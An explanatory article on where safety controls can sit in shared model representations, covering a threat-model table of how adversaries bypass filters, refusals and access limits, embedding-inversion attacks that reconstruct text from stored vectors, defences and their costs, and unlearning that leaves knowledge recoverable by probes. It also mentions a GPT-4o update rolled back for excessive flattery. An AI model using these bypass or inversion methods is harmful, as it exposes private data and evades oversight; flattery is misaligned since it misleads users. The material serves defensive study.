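# Whether Safety Controls Should Target Shared Learned Representations

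## What is a shared representation, and where can a safety control be placed?

A shared representation is the internal numerical encoding that one trained model produces and that many tasks or products reuse. The early and middle stages of a neural network turn an input, such as a sentence or an X-ray, into a list of numbers called a vector, and the last stage turns that vector into an answer. Programmers once wrote the rules for the first part by hand, separately for each problem. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) recounts that from about 2010 networks began to learn this part from raw text and pixels, and that after 2018 researchers came to accept that one network could serve a wide range of language tasks. The paper introduced the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many downstream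 tasks. Training a large model is so expensive that its makers must reuse it to justify the cost, as *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) points out.

A safety control can act on the shared encoding or on the output layers, filters and applications that developers build on top of it.

### One encoder, three products

The standard notation is y = h(g(x)), where x is the input, g is the backbone (also called the encoder), h is the head, and y is the output. The backbone turns the input into a representation, and the head, usually small, turns the representation into a label, an answer or the next word. *An Illusion of Unlearning* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) uses the most common concrete version, f(x) = Wφ(x) + b, where φ is the backbone and the head consists only of a table of weights W and offsets b.

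Suppose a clinic runs one text encoder behind three products: a search box for its help pages, a spam filter and a medical triage tool. A patient writes "My chest hurts when I climb the stairs," and the encoder returns a vector of three numbers, invented here for illustration, g(x) = (0.9, 0.1, 0.4). The triage head multiplies these by the weights (2, 0, 1), adds the results and subtracts 1 to get 1.2. The logistic function, which maps any score to a value between 0 and 1, turns that into a 77% probability that the case is urgent. The spam head applies the weights (−2, 3, 0) to the same vector and subtracts 0.5 to get −2, or a 12% probability of spam. The search box needs no trained head because it measures the angle between the patient's vector and the vector of each help page, then returns the closest page.

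Real encoders differ mainly in size. Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a current one from Google in *Gemini Embedding 2*. The model splits an input into tokens (short pieces of text, or their equivalent for images and sound), computes one vector per token, averages these vectors, and maps the average to a fixed-length vector of 3,072 numbers, called the embedding. Training moves a query's embedding closer to that of its matching passage and further from those of unrelated passages, so that inputs with related meanings end up with nearby embeddings. The vectors that a network computes at its intermediate layers are instead called activations or hidden states.

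Researchers also train heads solely to inspect a representation. One example is a linear probe, a linear predictor trained on activations while the backbone stays fixed. If the probe predicts an attribute well on new inputs, the activations contained information about that attribute. *OmniRAS* (2026), a benchmark for surgical video, states that whatever such a head recovers "must already be accessible from a representation it cannot alter." A probe's failure is weaker evidence that the information is absent, because a linear probe can miss information that a more flexible predictor would find. *Structuring occupational accident narratives for cross-sector safety analysis* (2026) therefore compares logistic regression, a linear method, with two nonlinear methods on the same fixed vectors.

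The effect of a control depends on where the clinic places it. If the clinic sets every weight in the triage head to zero, the tool stops flagging chest pain, but the vector remains (0.9, 0.1, 0.4), and anyone with access to such vectors and some labelled messages could train a new head. If the clinic instead alters the encoder so that the first number is always zero, the output of the unchanged triage head falls from 77% to 35%. The spam probability for the same message also rises from 12% to 45%, even though the clinic did not change the spam filter.

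### Four forms of reuse

In the simplest arrangement, a company runs an encoder over its documents once and stores the resulting vectors, or embeddings. Google's *Building with Gemini Embedding 2* advises developers to keep embeddings in a vector database, optionally shortened to 1,536 or 768 numbers, and to use them for tasks like clustering, text classification and anomaly detection. Because the database is separate from the model, a thief who copies it gets the vectors but not the encoder.

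Other developers freeze the backbone and train only a new head. In *DINOv3* (2025), researchers at Meta froze a 7-billion-parameter image encoder and built on its representations to match or beat the best existing systems in object detection, segmentation and depth estimation. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) tested the same frozen encoder on seven sets of chest X-rays, training only a head of about 2.1 million parameters, or about 0.03% of the whole model.

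Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on new data. Full fine-tuning changes g itself. A variant called LoRA takes less compute because it leaves the model's original weights, its numerical parameters, unchanged and trains small matrices added inside the network. *DinoDental* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning and with a frozen backbone. Anyone can use either fine-tuning method once a developer publishes the weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists uses that include models for under-resourced minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking.

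A company can also keep the weights on its own servers and sell access through an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. Thousands of products may then depend on one running copy. Some providers also sell fine-tuning through the API, so customers can change a model's weights without having a copy of them. One shared model can also be built from another. Shanbhogue and colleagues started their embedding model from the weights of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, so a product built on those embeddings depends on both models.

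### Where a control can sit

A threat model is a description of what an adversary wants, can see and can change. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks on generative AI partly by what the attacker can do. An attacker with query access can send inputs and receive outputs. One with resource control can change documents that the model will read at run time, and one with training data control can change some of the data it learns from. Model control is the ability to change the model's parameters, and NIST includes access through public fine-tuning services as well as downloadable weights. The table applies this approach to seven places where a safety control can be placed.

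| Place | What the control does | What an adversary needs to get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Data filtering removes chosen material before the model learns from it | The missing material, and a way to train the model on it or supply it in the input |
| Backbone weights | Unlearning removes chosen knowledge or abilities; circuit breaking makes harmful inputs produce different activations | Model control, to train the knowledge or behaviour back in; or query access, where the change has gaps |
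| Activations at run time | A monitor checks the activations during a request, or the operator alters them | A private copy of the weights, to run without the control; or query access and an input that the control misses |
| Stored vectors | The owner restricts, encrypts or transforms the database | A readable copy of the vectors and, usually, a way to query the encoder |
| Head or refusal behaviour | The head omits an answer, or the model declines a request | Access to the activations, to train a new head; for a chatbot, a prompt that avoids the refusal, or model control |
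| Text filters around the model | Separate software screens requests and answers | A private copy of the weights; or query access and wording that the filter misses |
| Conditions of access | The provider checks identities, limits use and closes accounts | An approved user's account, or the weights themselves |

Refusal shares a row with the head because both control what the model outputs, and a model can decline to give an answer while still containing the knowledge behind it. The two are built differently, though, since developers usually instil refusal through further training that changes much more than the last layer.

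Several entries in the right-hand column involve a private copy of the weights. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) call external filters "trivial" to disable for users with access to the model. They also compare two OpenAI releases to show that the developer of an open-weight model loses the ability to roll it back. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and returned to the previous version after outside evaluation found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because people can keep using the copies they already have.

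*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes from this that every safeguard it discusses becomes unenforceable once weights are open. That is right for the measures it names as reasons (monitoring, revocation, secure fine-tuning and output screening), since each assumes that the developer still controls the deployment. But it is too strong for anything the developer did to the model before release. If the training data lacked a body of knowledge, the published model lacks it too, and Bengio and colleagues report that filtering training data in this way can make open-weight models more resistant to harmful fine-tuning. Changes to the backbone also remain in the published model, though how long they last once a hostile user has it is a separate question.

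Safety controls can also fail when a model is hosted. Bengio and colleagues cite a crowd-sourced effort that collected over 60,000 successful attacks, each of which made a leading model violate its developer's usage policy. Providers respond by layering controls, for instance by placing a safety-trained model between an input filter and an output filter, so that a single failure is not enough for an attack to succeed.

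Some of the listed places for a control do not exist in some models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* observes that biological foundation models do not represent intent and cannot refuse a request, so external controls must provide most of the protection. The clinic's text encoder cannot refuse either, because it returns a vector for any text and produces no answer to withhold.

Possession of a model also comes in degrees. Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access, from a model that outsiders cannot use to one whose weights, data and code anyone may download and alter. Casper and colleagues discuss another arrangement, in which the user's device runs some layers and the provider's server runs the rest. Attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions of small models, but nobody yet knows how the effort required grows with the model's size and the share of it that stays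 private.

### The case for the shared part, and the case against it

The argument for intervening in the backbone starts from what Bommasani and colleagues call homogenisation, the consolidation of many applications onto the same methods and then onto the same few models. In 2021 they wrote that almost all leading language systems were already adaptations of a handful of models such as BERT and T5. They saw "extremely high leverage" in this, because improving the common model can benefit everything built on it. They also warned that adapted models inherit the common model's defects and that it becomes a single point of failure. Five years later, Bengio and colleagues describe the same structure at a larger scale, with a small number of models underlying applications in healthcare, finance and education that together affect billions of people. On this view, one repair in g could do what no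 control in h can and reach every use, including those whose developers lack the skill and money to build their own safeguards.

How far flaws and repairs spread is an empirical question, and the argument's own proponents have treated it as one. *Picking on the Same Person*, a follow-up to the 2021 report, found that sharing training data appeared to make outcomes more uniform across systems, then tested shared models separately. A head or a round of fine-tuning can change how an inherited defect affects a product, so products can inherit the same defect to different degrees.

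The opposing argument is that harm depends on use. The same passage about gaps in a country's defences against biological attack can help a public health official or a terrorist, and its encoding doesn't show which of them is reading it. Bommasani and colleagues concede much of this. A recurring theme of their report is that people can reason more easily about the impact of a specific system with specific users than about a foundation model from which any number of unforeseen systems may be built. NIST adds that the application brings risks of its own, such as the exposure of data that only that application holds. The downstream developer, who builds the product, knows who its users are and how a mistake would harm them, while the maker of the encoder mostly does not. Some critics go further and deny that safety is a property of a model at all.

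Both arguments can be sound. The maker of the backbone can change every product built on it but knows little about any of them, while a downstream developer can change only its own product but knows it well. Whether reach or knowledge of the product should count for more in a given case depends on the answers to three questions.

Where a safety control can be placed depends partly on who holds the representation. If a clinic's supplier runs the encoder on its own servers, the supplier can monitor and screen requests and cut off a customer. If the clinic has downloaded the weights, the supplier can rely only on the controls it built into the file. If a thief has the clinic's database of patient messages in vector form, a filter on the search box does not protect that data.

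Where to place a control also depends on what it must prevent. The clinic might fear that someone will reconstruct a patient's message from its vector, that an insurer will infer a pregnancy from that vector, or that the triage tool will miss heart attacks in one group of patients. If it had deployed a chatbot, it might instead fear that the chatbot would give dangerous instructions. Restricting access to the database would help prevent the reconstruction and the inference, but not the missed heart attacks or the dangerous instructions.

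A safety control on an encoder shared by a spam filter and a triage tool must leave both working. Removing everything about poisons from the encoder would barely affect the spam filter, but the triage tool would then have trouble recognising a parent's message about a child who has swallowed drain cleaner.

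## How much do stored embeddings reveal about the text behind them?

Systems that search documents by meaning must compute the documents' embeddings in advance, because encoding the whole collection for each query would take far too long. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up relevant passages and adds them to a chatbot's prompt, depends on the same stored vectors. Some organisations keep only the vectors and discard the text. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) describes a common assumption behind such systems, that embeddings are private by construction because they keep a text's meaning and lose its wording. On that assumption, a firm that holds only vectors complies with a policy of data minimisation, which means keeping no more personal data than it needs.

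The assumption is false for short texts. Once a thief has copied the clinic's stored vectors, g(x), controls on the triage head or the search box make no difference, because the thief doesn't need to use either.

Deletion is a good example of a control applied in the wrong place. Most vector databases search by following links from each vector to its neighbours. Removing a vector would break those links, so the software usually just marks the record as deleted and leaves it out of the results. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) deleted 500 of 5,000 records from ChromaDB, a widely used vector database. Queries for the deleted records returned nothing, but the files on disk still contained all 500 vectors, practically identical to the originals. An operator could truthfully tell a patient that the system returns no record of their message while the vector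 remains on the disk and in every backup.

### Guess, embed, compare, correct

Embedding inversion means reconstructing an input x from its embedding e = g(x). An attacker with access to the encoder g can check a guess by embedding it and comparing the result with e, even though g can't simply be run backwards. Suppose the attacker has stolen the vector (0.9, 0.1, 0.4), which stands for "My chest hurts when I climb the stairs." A first guess, "I get tired at work," might have the embedding (0.6, 0.5, 0.2). The cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, is 0.84. A second guess, "My chest hurts when I walk," might give (0.8, 0.2, 0.4) and a similarity of 0.99. The second guess is closer, so the attacker can base the third on it.

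Vec2text (Morris, Kuleshov, Shmatikov and Rush, 2023) uses two trained language models to reconstruct text from its embedding, because there are far too many possible sentences to guess blindly. The first model turns the target embedding e into a rough draft. The second, called the corrector, takes e, the draft's words, the draft's embedding ê and the difference e − ê, and writes a new draft. The software embeds the new draft and repeats the correction. In its best setting, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly, while earlier methods had recovered either unordered words or sentences with a similar meaning.

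This is less surprising given the size of the vector. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 32,000 takes about 15 bits, so a 32-token text takes about 480. The encoder in that test, GTR-base, outputs 768 numbers, which occupy 24,576 bits at the usual precision, or about fifty times as many as the exact wording requires. The experiment was still needed to show that so much of the wording survives, because developers train an encoder to place related texts near each other, which doesn't require it to preserve word order.

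Seputis and Langerak (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the work with the original trained models and recovered 94% of 1,000 such texts exactly. The first draft never matched the original exactly, but after 20 corrections 58% did. Going to 50 corrections added almost nothing until the researchers also kept several competing drafts, which raised the share to 94%.

The method's accuracy varied with text length. For passages of about 81 tokens encoded with ada-002, an older OpenAI encoder, exact recovery was 8% in both the original study and the reproduction. For 32-token texts encoded with the same model, the original study reported 61% and the reproduction only 5%. Seputis and Langerak suspect the gap arose because Morris's group never released the inversion model for that length, so they had to use one trained on longer texts. The BLEU score measures overlap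 in short word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100. On material unlike the training data, it ranged from 95 for Quora questions of about 16 tokens to 8 for news texts of 128 tokens.

They also tried to recover passwords, which have little meaning for an embedding to capture. They recovered 36% of weak passwords, 22% of medium ones and 4% of strong ones from ada-002 vectors, but none from GTR-base vectors.

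### Current commercial encoders

Elaasar and Lopes trained vec2text on two newer commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and on GTR-base for comparison. They tested 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories and allowed up to five corrections per text. The table shows the share of texts they recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

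| Type of text | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short code snippets | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The 47.4% figure comes from health-related instructions in a public collection of prompts, not from patient records. Elaasar and Lopes selected instructions that contained a word like "symptom" or "drug". Many may begin with stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", which a language model can guess without much help from the vector. The researchers ran no baseline without the embedding, so they cannot tell how much of the recovered text came from the embedding and how much from the model's guesses. They warn against extending the result to clinical notes.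 They also used a single attack and a single training run, computed no confidence intervals, and did not count how often the attack recovered names or numbers.

These rates are not an upper limit, however, because they were measured with only five corrections, and the reproduction got better results with 50. Training a corrector also took modest computing resources, one to two days on five graphics processors.

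A thief doesn't need to recover the exact text. Chakraborttii and colleagues measured the recovery of personal details instead, using 1,000 invented clinical records. From the deleted vectors they recovered the patient's surname in 49.9% of cases and the diagnosis in 28.0%, but no dates of birth or medical record numbers. To check that the inverter was not just producing common surnames, they ran it on 200 random vectors, and none of the names it produced was right. They recovered gender in 73.4% of cases, which is less impressive because random guessing would be right about half the time.

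Real hospital notes were much harder to reconstruct. The standard inverter's reconstructions had almost nothing in common with the originals, scoring about 0.5 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. After the researchers adapted the inverter to medical text and improved its search, the score reached 23 on the records they retained. A poor result on specialised text may therefore reflect the limits of the inverter more than a lack of information in the vectors, and someone who steals a database today can try again when better inverters arrive.

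A thief can sometimes identify the person behind an embedding without inverting it. In a test with photographs of 158 people, Chakraborttii and colleagues matched 99% of deleted face embeddings to the right person by comparing them with embeddings still in the database.

### How little an adversary needs

A Vec2text user must know which encoder produced the vectors, be able to query it, and have a large set of texts with their embeddings to train on. Later methods have relaxed each of these requirements, though usually not all at once.

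*Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024) removed the need for queries. The attacker needs only a small leaked set of texts and their vectors to train a substitute for the victim's encoder. Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, reduced the leaked set to between one and 1,000 texts. Their attacker trains a text generator on public data, using any encoder the attacker chooses, and uses the leaked pairs only to find a matrix W that maps the victim's vectors E_V onto the attacker's vectors E_A by minimising the squared error ‖E_V W − E_A‖². With 1,000 leaked texts, ALGEN scored about 41 in ROUGE-L on two OpenAI encoders, while vec2text scored under 20 on the encoders for which Chen et al. trained it with equally little data.

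The claim that a single leaked text is enough for a partly successful attack deserves some scepticism, because it rests on a ROUGE-L score of about 10, and random vectors scored 7. With 30 texts the score passed 20, which is stronger evidence.

The attack in *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) needs no leaked texts and no training. A general-purpose language model proposes sentences, and the attacker queries the victim's encoder to see which are close. The paper reports 1.8 times the ROUGE-L of its baselines. The attack requires access to the encoder, but this is usually easy to get when the encoder is a commercial service open to any customer. *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) avoids the repeated queries by generating the text from the vector without re-embedding each draft.

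Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026) show in *Embedding Inference Attack* that a company gains little protection by keeping its choice of encoder secret. They identified the encoder behind a search system from only the set of documents it returned, without seeing vectors, similarity scores or the order of the results. Their method assumes that the documents are public and that the encoder is on a known list of candidates. The second assumption is often realistic because the large vendors publish the names of their models.

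### Translation between embedding spaces

A thief may have only vectors, from an encoder that nobody can identify or query. Two encoders generally assign unrelated numbers to the same sentence, so an inverter built for one is useless on the raw output of the other. However, *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to translate between two encoders' vectors without any matching pairs.

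Their method, vec2vec, takes a large set of vectors from each of two encoders, with each set computed from different texts. It trains a network to map vectors from either encoder into a common space and then into the other encoder's space. Training pushes the network to make translated vectors indistinguishable from genuine ones, to return a vector to its starting point when it is translated there and back, and to keep the vectors of similar texts similar.

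To test a translation, Jha and colleagues looked for its nearest neighbour among 8,192 genuine vectors from the target encoder. If the translation is good, that neighbour comes from the same text. Across 20 pairings of text encoders, this happened between 82% and 100% of the time, against about 0.01% by chance. Six of these pairings make the method look better than it is, because both encoders descend from the language model BERT and their vectors matched almost perfectly without translation. In the other 14, untranslated vectors essentially never matched, while vec2vec's translations matched at least 82% of the time.

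The method performed much worse on data unlike its training data. On hospital records, and with encoders from different model families, the match rate fell to between 1% and 60%. With CLIP, an encoder trained on images as well as text, it ranged from 0% to 72%. The method also needs many vectors from the unknown encoder. In one pairing, it matched 81% of texts after training on 50,000 vectors but only 1% after training on 10,000, so a small clinic's database might not contain enough.

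After translation, an existing inversion method can reconstruct text from the embeddings. Jha and colleagues tried this on 50 emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron, with GPT-4o judging whether each reconstruction revealed anything about the original. For the most favourable pairings, 80% of the reconstructions did. The test was lenient because any leaked information counted. For example, an email with the subject "Enron Bashing on Frontline" was reconstructed as a garbled phrase about an employee complaint to the public. From that, a journalist would know which email to look for, but not what it said.

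*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) showed that the translation can be much simpler. Its method fits a matrix that is close to a rotation. A rotation preserves every angle and length, so the method can succeed only if the two encoders already arrange their texts in nearly the same pattern. On the same 20 pairings, it found the right match 96% to 100% of the time. It needed about 26,000 vectors from each encoder and under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec takes one to seven days on a graphics processor.

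So encoders with different designs and training data can end up with almost the same arrangement of meanings, rotated differently. Jha and colleagues propose a strong version of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, in which networks trained with the same objective on the same kind of data converge on a common structure, and one can learn to translate between them without matched examples. The evidence so far is too narrow to call this structure universal. Dar drew all the vectors from one collection of questions and Wikipedia passages, and the weak results on hospital records and CLIP suggest that the agreement is closest for ordinary prose. Still, the finding is strong enough to show that a company can't rely on its encoder's private coordinate system to keep its data unreadable.

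### What the defences cost

Protecting a live database is difficult because search and inversion both depend on a vector's position reflecting what its text means. In *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured retrieval quality and text recovery on ten document collections. They scored retrieval with NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the results. They scored recovery with ROUGE-1, which measures the overlap in individual words and is given here on a scale of 0 to 100. The table combines their results with those of the other tests.

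| Defence | Effect on retrieval | Effect on recovery | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light noise (standard deviation 0.01 per number) | NDCG changes by 0.013 at most | Vec2text falls from 69–98 to 36–44 in ROUGE-1 | Feng and colleagues |
| Heavy noise (privacy budget of 10) | Search finds 0.4% of the right results | ROUGE-L falls from 21 to 8, about chance level | Chakraborttii and colleagues |
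| Rounding to 8 bits | Almost none | BLEU falls from 59 to 19 on one collection, 36 to 27 on another | Seputis and Langerak |
| Secret rotation | None, if queries are rotated too | ROUGE-L falls from 21 to 7, then returns to 21 once the rotation leaks | Chakraborttii and colleagues |
| Shadow queries in place of documents | NDCG changes by between −0.075 and +0.038 | ROUGE-1 falls to 21–33 | Feng and colleagues |
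| Encryption of deleted vectors, with the key destroyed | Search finds 90% of the right results while the encrypted vectors stay in the index | Nothing recovered | Chakraborttii and colleagues |

Noise that ruins an exact reconstruction can leave an approximate one nearly intact. In the table, light noise seems to protect text with little loss of usefulness, but only because Feng and colleagues tested it against vec2text. When Chen and colleagues added the same amount of noise to vectors from the same encoder, ALGEN's ROUGE-L score fell only from 37 to 34. Five times as much noise lowered the score to 22, but by then the accuracy of a classifier using the vectors had also dropped from 60.5% to 46.5%.

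Differential privacy is a more formal way to add noise. It uses a "privacy budget" to limit how much the output can depend on any one input, and a smaller budget means more noise. Chakraborttii and colleagues found no useful setting. Even at a very lax budget of 100, search found only 56% of the right results.

Chen and colleagues tested two other differentially private mechanisms and counted them as failures too, because more than a quarter of the unprotected ROUGE-L score remained. But at a privacy budget of 12, the scores were between 11 and 13, and random vectors scored 12, so ALGEN was recovering nothing. Classification accuracy at that setting was almost unchanged. This looks like a successful defense against ALGEN, although Chen and colleagues did not test retrieval, and Kim and colleagues report that differential privacy does not stop Zero2Text.

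Companies often round the numbers in their vectors to save space, but the evidence on whether this protects the text is mixed. Seputis and Langerak recommend rounding as a simple defence. Chakraborttii and colleagues found that 8-bit rounding preserved 93% of their reconstruction score, and that even rounding to one bit per number preserved 59%. The most likely explanation is that their reconstructions were already loose, with a ROUGE-L of 21, so they had little fine detail to lose. If so, rounding protects the exact wording better than the gist.

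Secret transformations have the worst record. One proposal multiplies every vector by a secret number, but Feng and colleagues point out that rescaling the vectors to a standard length cancels it. A secret rotation works better while it stays secret, but the server needs the rotation matrix for every search, so a thief who reaches the server's configuration files can take it along with the vectors. Chen and colleagues tried a secret linear transformation and a secret reordering of each vector's numbers, and the ALGEN attack kept between 82% and 97% of its score in the results they list. This is expected, because ALGEN already fits a linear map between two embedding spaces, and that map can account for the secret transformation too. Dar's result suggests that software can find the rotation between two unrelated encoders without any matching pairs. If so, it should also be able to find a rotation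 that the owner applied on purpose, given enough stolen vectors, though Dar did not test this.

In Feng and colleagues' own defence, a language model writes ten questions that each document could answer, and the database stores the embeddings of these "shadow queries" instead of the document's own embedding. An attacker who inverts a stored embedding therefore gets a question. When the attacker knew about the defence and combined several vectors, the average ROUGE-1 recovery score rose from 27 to 34, still well below the undefended level. The defence could work for a long report in which each question covers one small part. It would protect the clinic less, because "What causes chest pain on the stairs?" reveals most of what the patient wrote.

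Encryption is the only defence in the table that reduced recovery to zero. Without the key, an encrypted vector looks like random noise, so better inverters would not weaken the protection. The key must be gone, however, and Chakraborttii and colleagues warn that ordinary database software can leave a deleted key recoverable from the disk. Encryption also does not protect copies made beforehand. The larger limitation is that Chakraborttii and colleagues encrypt only records that nobody wants to search any more. To search live records without decrypting them, an operator would need homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) include it in their survey of defences, *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. In principle it can leave the ranking of results nearly unchanged, and its drawback is mainly the extra computation.

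For most organisations, that leaves access control, which doesn't reduce retrieval quality but gives no protection once a copy has leaked. Elaasar and Lopes recommend giving embeddings the access and retention rules that would suit their source text. An owner worried about only one inference, such as a pregnancy, could try to remove that attribute from every vector, but the rest of the message would remain open to inversion. The clinic should guard its patients' vectors, including backups, as carefully as their messages, whether or not embeddings legally count as personal data.

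## If a model stops giving an answer, is the knowledge gone from inside it?

An image classifier with three classes (aeroplane, cat and dog) might have a backbone that turns every picture into two numbers. In this example, all the pictures of a class land very close to one point, the class mean, which is (1, 0) for aeroplanes, (−0.5, 0.87) for cats and (−0.5, −0.87) for dogs. The head has one row of weights per class, equal to that class's mean. For a picture at (1, 0), the three rows give scores of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the classifier answers "aeroplane".

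To remove aeroplanes, the owner now changes only the first row, from (1, 0) to (−1, 0). An aeroplane then scores −1 as an aeroplane and −0.5 as a cat or a dog, so accuracy on aeroplanes falls from 100% to zero. A cat scores 0.5 as an aeroplane, 1 as a cat and −0.5 as a dog, so the classifier still gets it right, and the same is true of dogs. But every aeroplane is still represented as (1, 0), and anyone who can read those two numbers can restore the class by writing a new row.

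Unlearning researchers call the material to be removed the forget set and everything else the retain set, and they have mostly judged methods by the model's accuracy on each. The one-row edit gets a perfect score on that test. Many real unlearning methods do something similar, although showing this takes more care than it does in the example.

### The mismatch between features and classifier

Gao and colleagues used seven unlearning methods to remove classes from image classifiers. They used three collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 (10 classes), CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes). After each removal, they froze the backbone and trained a linear probe on all the classes, including the forgotten ones.

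One of the methods, random-label unlearning, trains the model further on the pictures it is meant to forget, using randomly chosen wrong labels. On CIFAR-10 with one class forgotten, it cut the model's accuracy on that class from 93.98% to 0%, while the probe's accuracy fell only from 94.02% to 92.49%. The model's output accuracy dropped to almost zero within the first few training steps, but the probe's accuracy barely changed throughout.

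The cause is a mismatch between the features and the classifier. Pictures of the forgotten class still cluster around their mean, but the head's row for that class no longer points towards it, while the other rows still match their own class means. Gao and colleagues also derive this mathematically for a method that raises the model's error on the forget set. If the class means μ are evenly spread and stay fixed, the best new row for the forgotten class k is −(1 − γ)μₖ, with γ between 0 and 1, which is a somewhat shortened version of the flipped row in the example. Each remaining row becomes a mixture of its own mean and a little of μₖ.

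They then ran the unlearning methods again with the backbone locked, so that only the head could change. Random-label unlearning scored 0% on the forgotten class and 93.39% on the rest, compared with 0% and 92.93% when it could change the whole network. An owner therefore can't tell from the usual scores whether a method altered the backbone at all.

*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (Habbati, Merlo and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why the changes fall where they do. Training adjusts each weight in proportion to its gradient, which is how strongly the error depends on that weight. On CIFAR-10, about 99% of the squared gradient for random-label unlearning lay in the last part of the network. The figure for pictures from the retain set was about 95%, so the concentration is a general property of the trained network and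 has little to do with the class being removed. Moving the edit to earlier layers doesn't solve the problem. When the researchers froze the late layers and forced all the changes into the early ones, the model could still stop naming the class, but a linear probe could still pick it out.

### What a model that never saw the class would score

Unlearning methods try to match a model retrained from scratch without the forget set, so that it never trained on that data. On CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues' retrained model scored 0% on the missing class at the output, as expected, but a linear probe on its features scored 77.35%.

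This happens because good features are general. A network that has learned to tell birds from ships and trucks has features for things like wings, sky and metal, which also distinguish aeroplanes. The probe's training data then supplies the missing label, "aeroplane", for that group of pictures. A probe score measures how easily someone could learn the class from the model's features, including those it learned from other classes. The 92.49% after random-label unlearning should therefore be compared with the 77.35% scored by a model trained without the class, rather than with zero or the 10% expected from guessing.

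The table gives the probe's accuracy on the forgotten classes, in per cent, for six of these comparisons.

| Classes removed | Original model | After random-label unlearning | Retrained without the classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 (CIFAR-10) | 94.02 | 92.49 | 77.35 |
| 3 of 10 (CIFAR-10) | 94.00 | 90.25 | 67.33 |
| 1 of 100 (CIFAR-100) | 75.00 | 79.00 | 85.20 |
| 10 of 100 (CIFAR-100) | 75.90 | 72.08 | 60.94 |
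| 1 of 200 (Tiny-ImageNet) | 60.80 | 58.00 | 46.40 |
| 20 of 200 (Tiny-ImageNet) | 66.08 | 57.82 | 30.36 |

In five of the six rows, random-label unlearning left the classes much easier to recover than retraining did, so the main finding still holds. In the row for one class of a hundred, the probe did better on the retrained model than on the original, which had been trained on the class, so a probe score in that setting can't be used to measure leftover knowledge. Comparison with the retrained model also changes how other methods should be judged. With one class of CIFAR-10 removed, a method called SCRUB left a probe accuracy of 74.79%, which is slightly below the retrained model's and so does not show that SCRUB failed.

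Saying the knowledge is "gone" can mean that the model is as it would have been had it never seen the data, or that nobody can get the information out of its features. A model retrained without the data meets the first standard by definition but can fail the second badly. If a patient asks a clinic to delete her messages from a training set, the first standard seems right, because she has a claim over the use of her data but not over general information about chest pain in the model. If the worry is that a model could help someone make a poison, the second matters more, because the harm is the same whether the ability came from the deleted documents or from general chemistry. Gao and colleagues aim for the second standard, and their remedy, which ties the head to the class means, is one of several attempts to remove information from the features themselves.

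The baseline also has to come from the same experiment. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, used the same dataset and type of network, but a probe on their retrained model scored only 45.14%. They started from weights trained on CIFAR-100 and trained each probe for ten passes through the data, and either choice might account for some of the gap. SCRUB scored 46.02% in their test, 29 points lower than in the earlier study. The SCRUB results are still consistent, because in each study it scored within three points of that study's retrained model. The broader finding is also the same in both, since several other methods that Yong and colleagues tested scored 0% at the output but between 70% and 83% under the probe, far above the retrained model's 45%.

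Sometimes the baseline shows that a test is uninformative. Habbati and colleagues tried to recognise a forgotten class from the average features of just five examples. On CIFAR-10, this worked 93% to 94% of the time after random-label unlearning with various restrictions on which weights could change, and 41.5% of the time on a retrained model. On CIFAR-100, the unlearned models scored between 25.5% and 27.4%, but the retrained model also scored 25.5%, and an untrained network scored 22.4%. The researchers rightly don't call this successful unlearning. Five examples were too few to identify such a narrowly defined class, even from features that might well contain it.

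### Similar to a retrained model, or just different?

A probe tests only one narrow property, so Yong and colleagues also compared the overall arrangement of features in unlearned and retrained models. They retrained ten models from different random starts to see how much such models differ among themselves, and held back another as a check. Their main measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), is 1 when two networks place the same inputs in the same pattern and close to 0 when the patterns are unrelated. On pictures of the forgotten class, the held-back model averaged 0.80 against the ten, while SCRUB, which had passed the probe test, averaged only 0.52. All seven unlearning methods, including SCRUB, fell outside the range that the retrained models covered.

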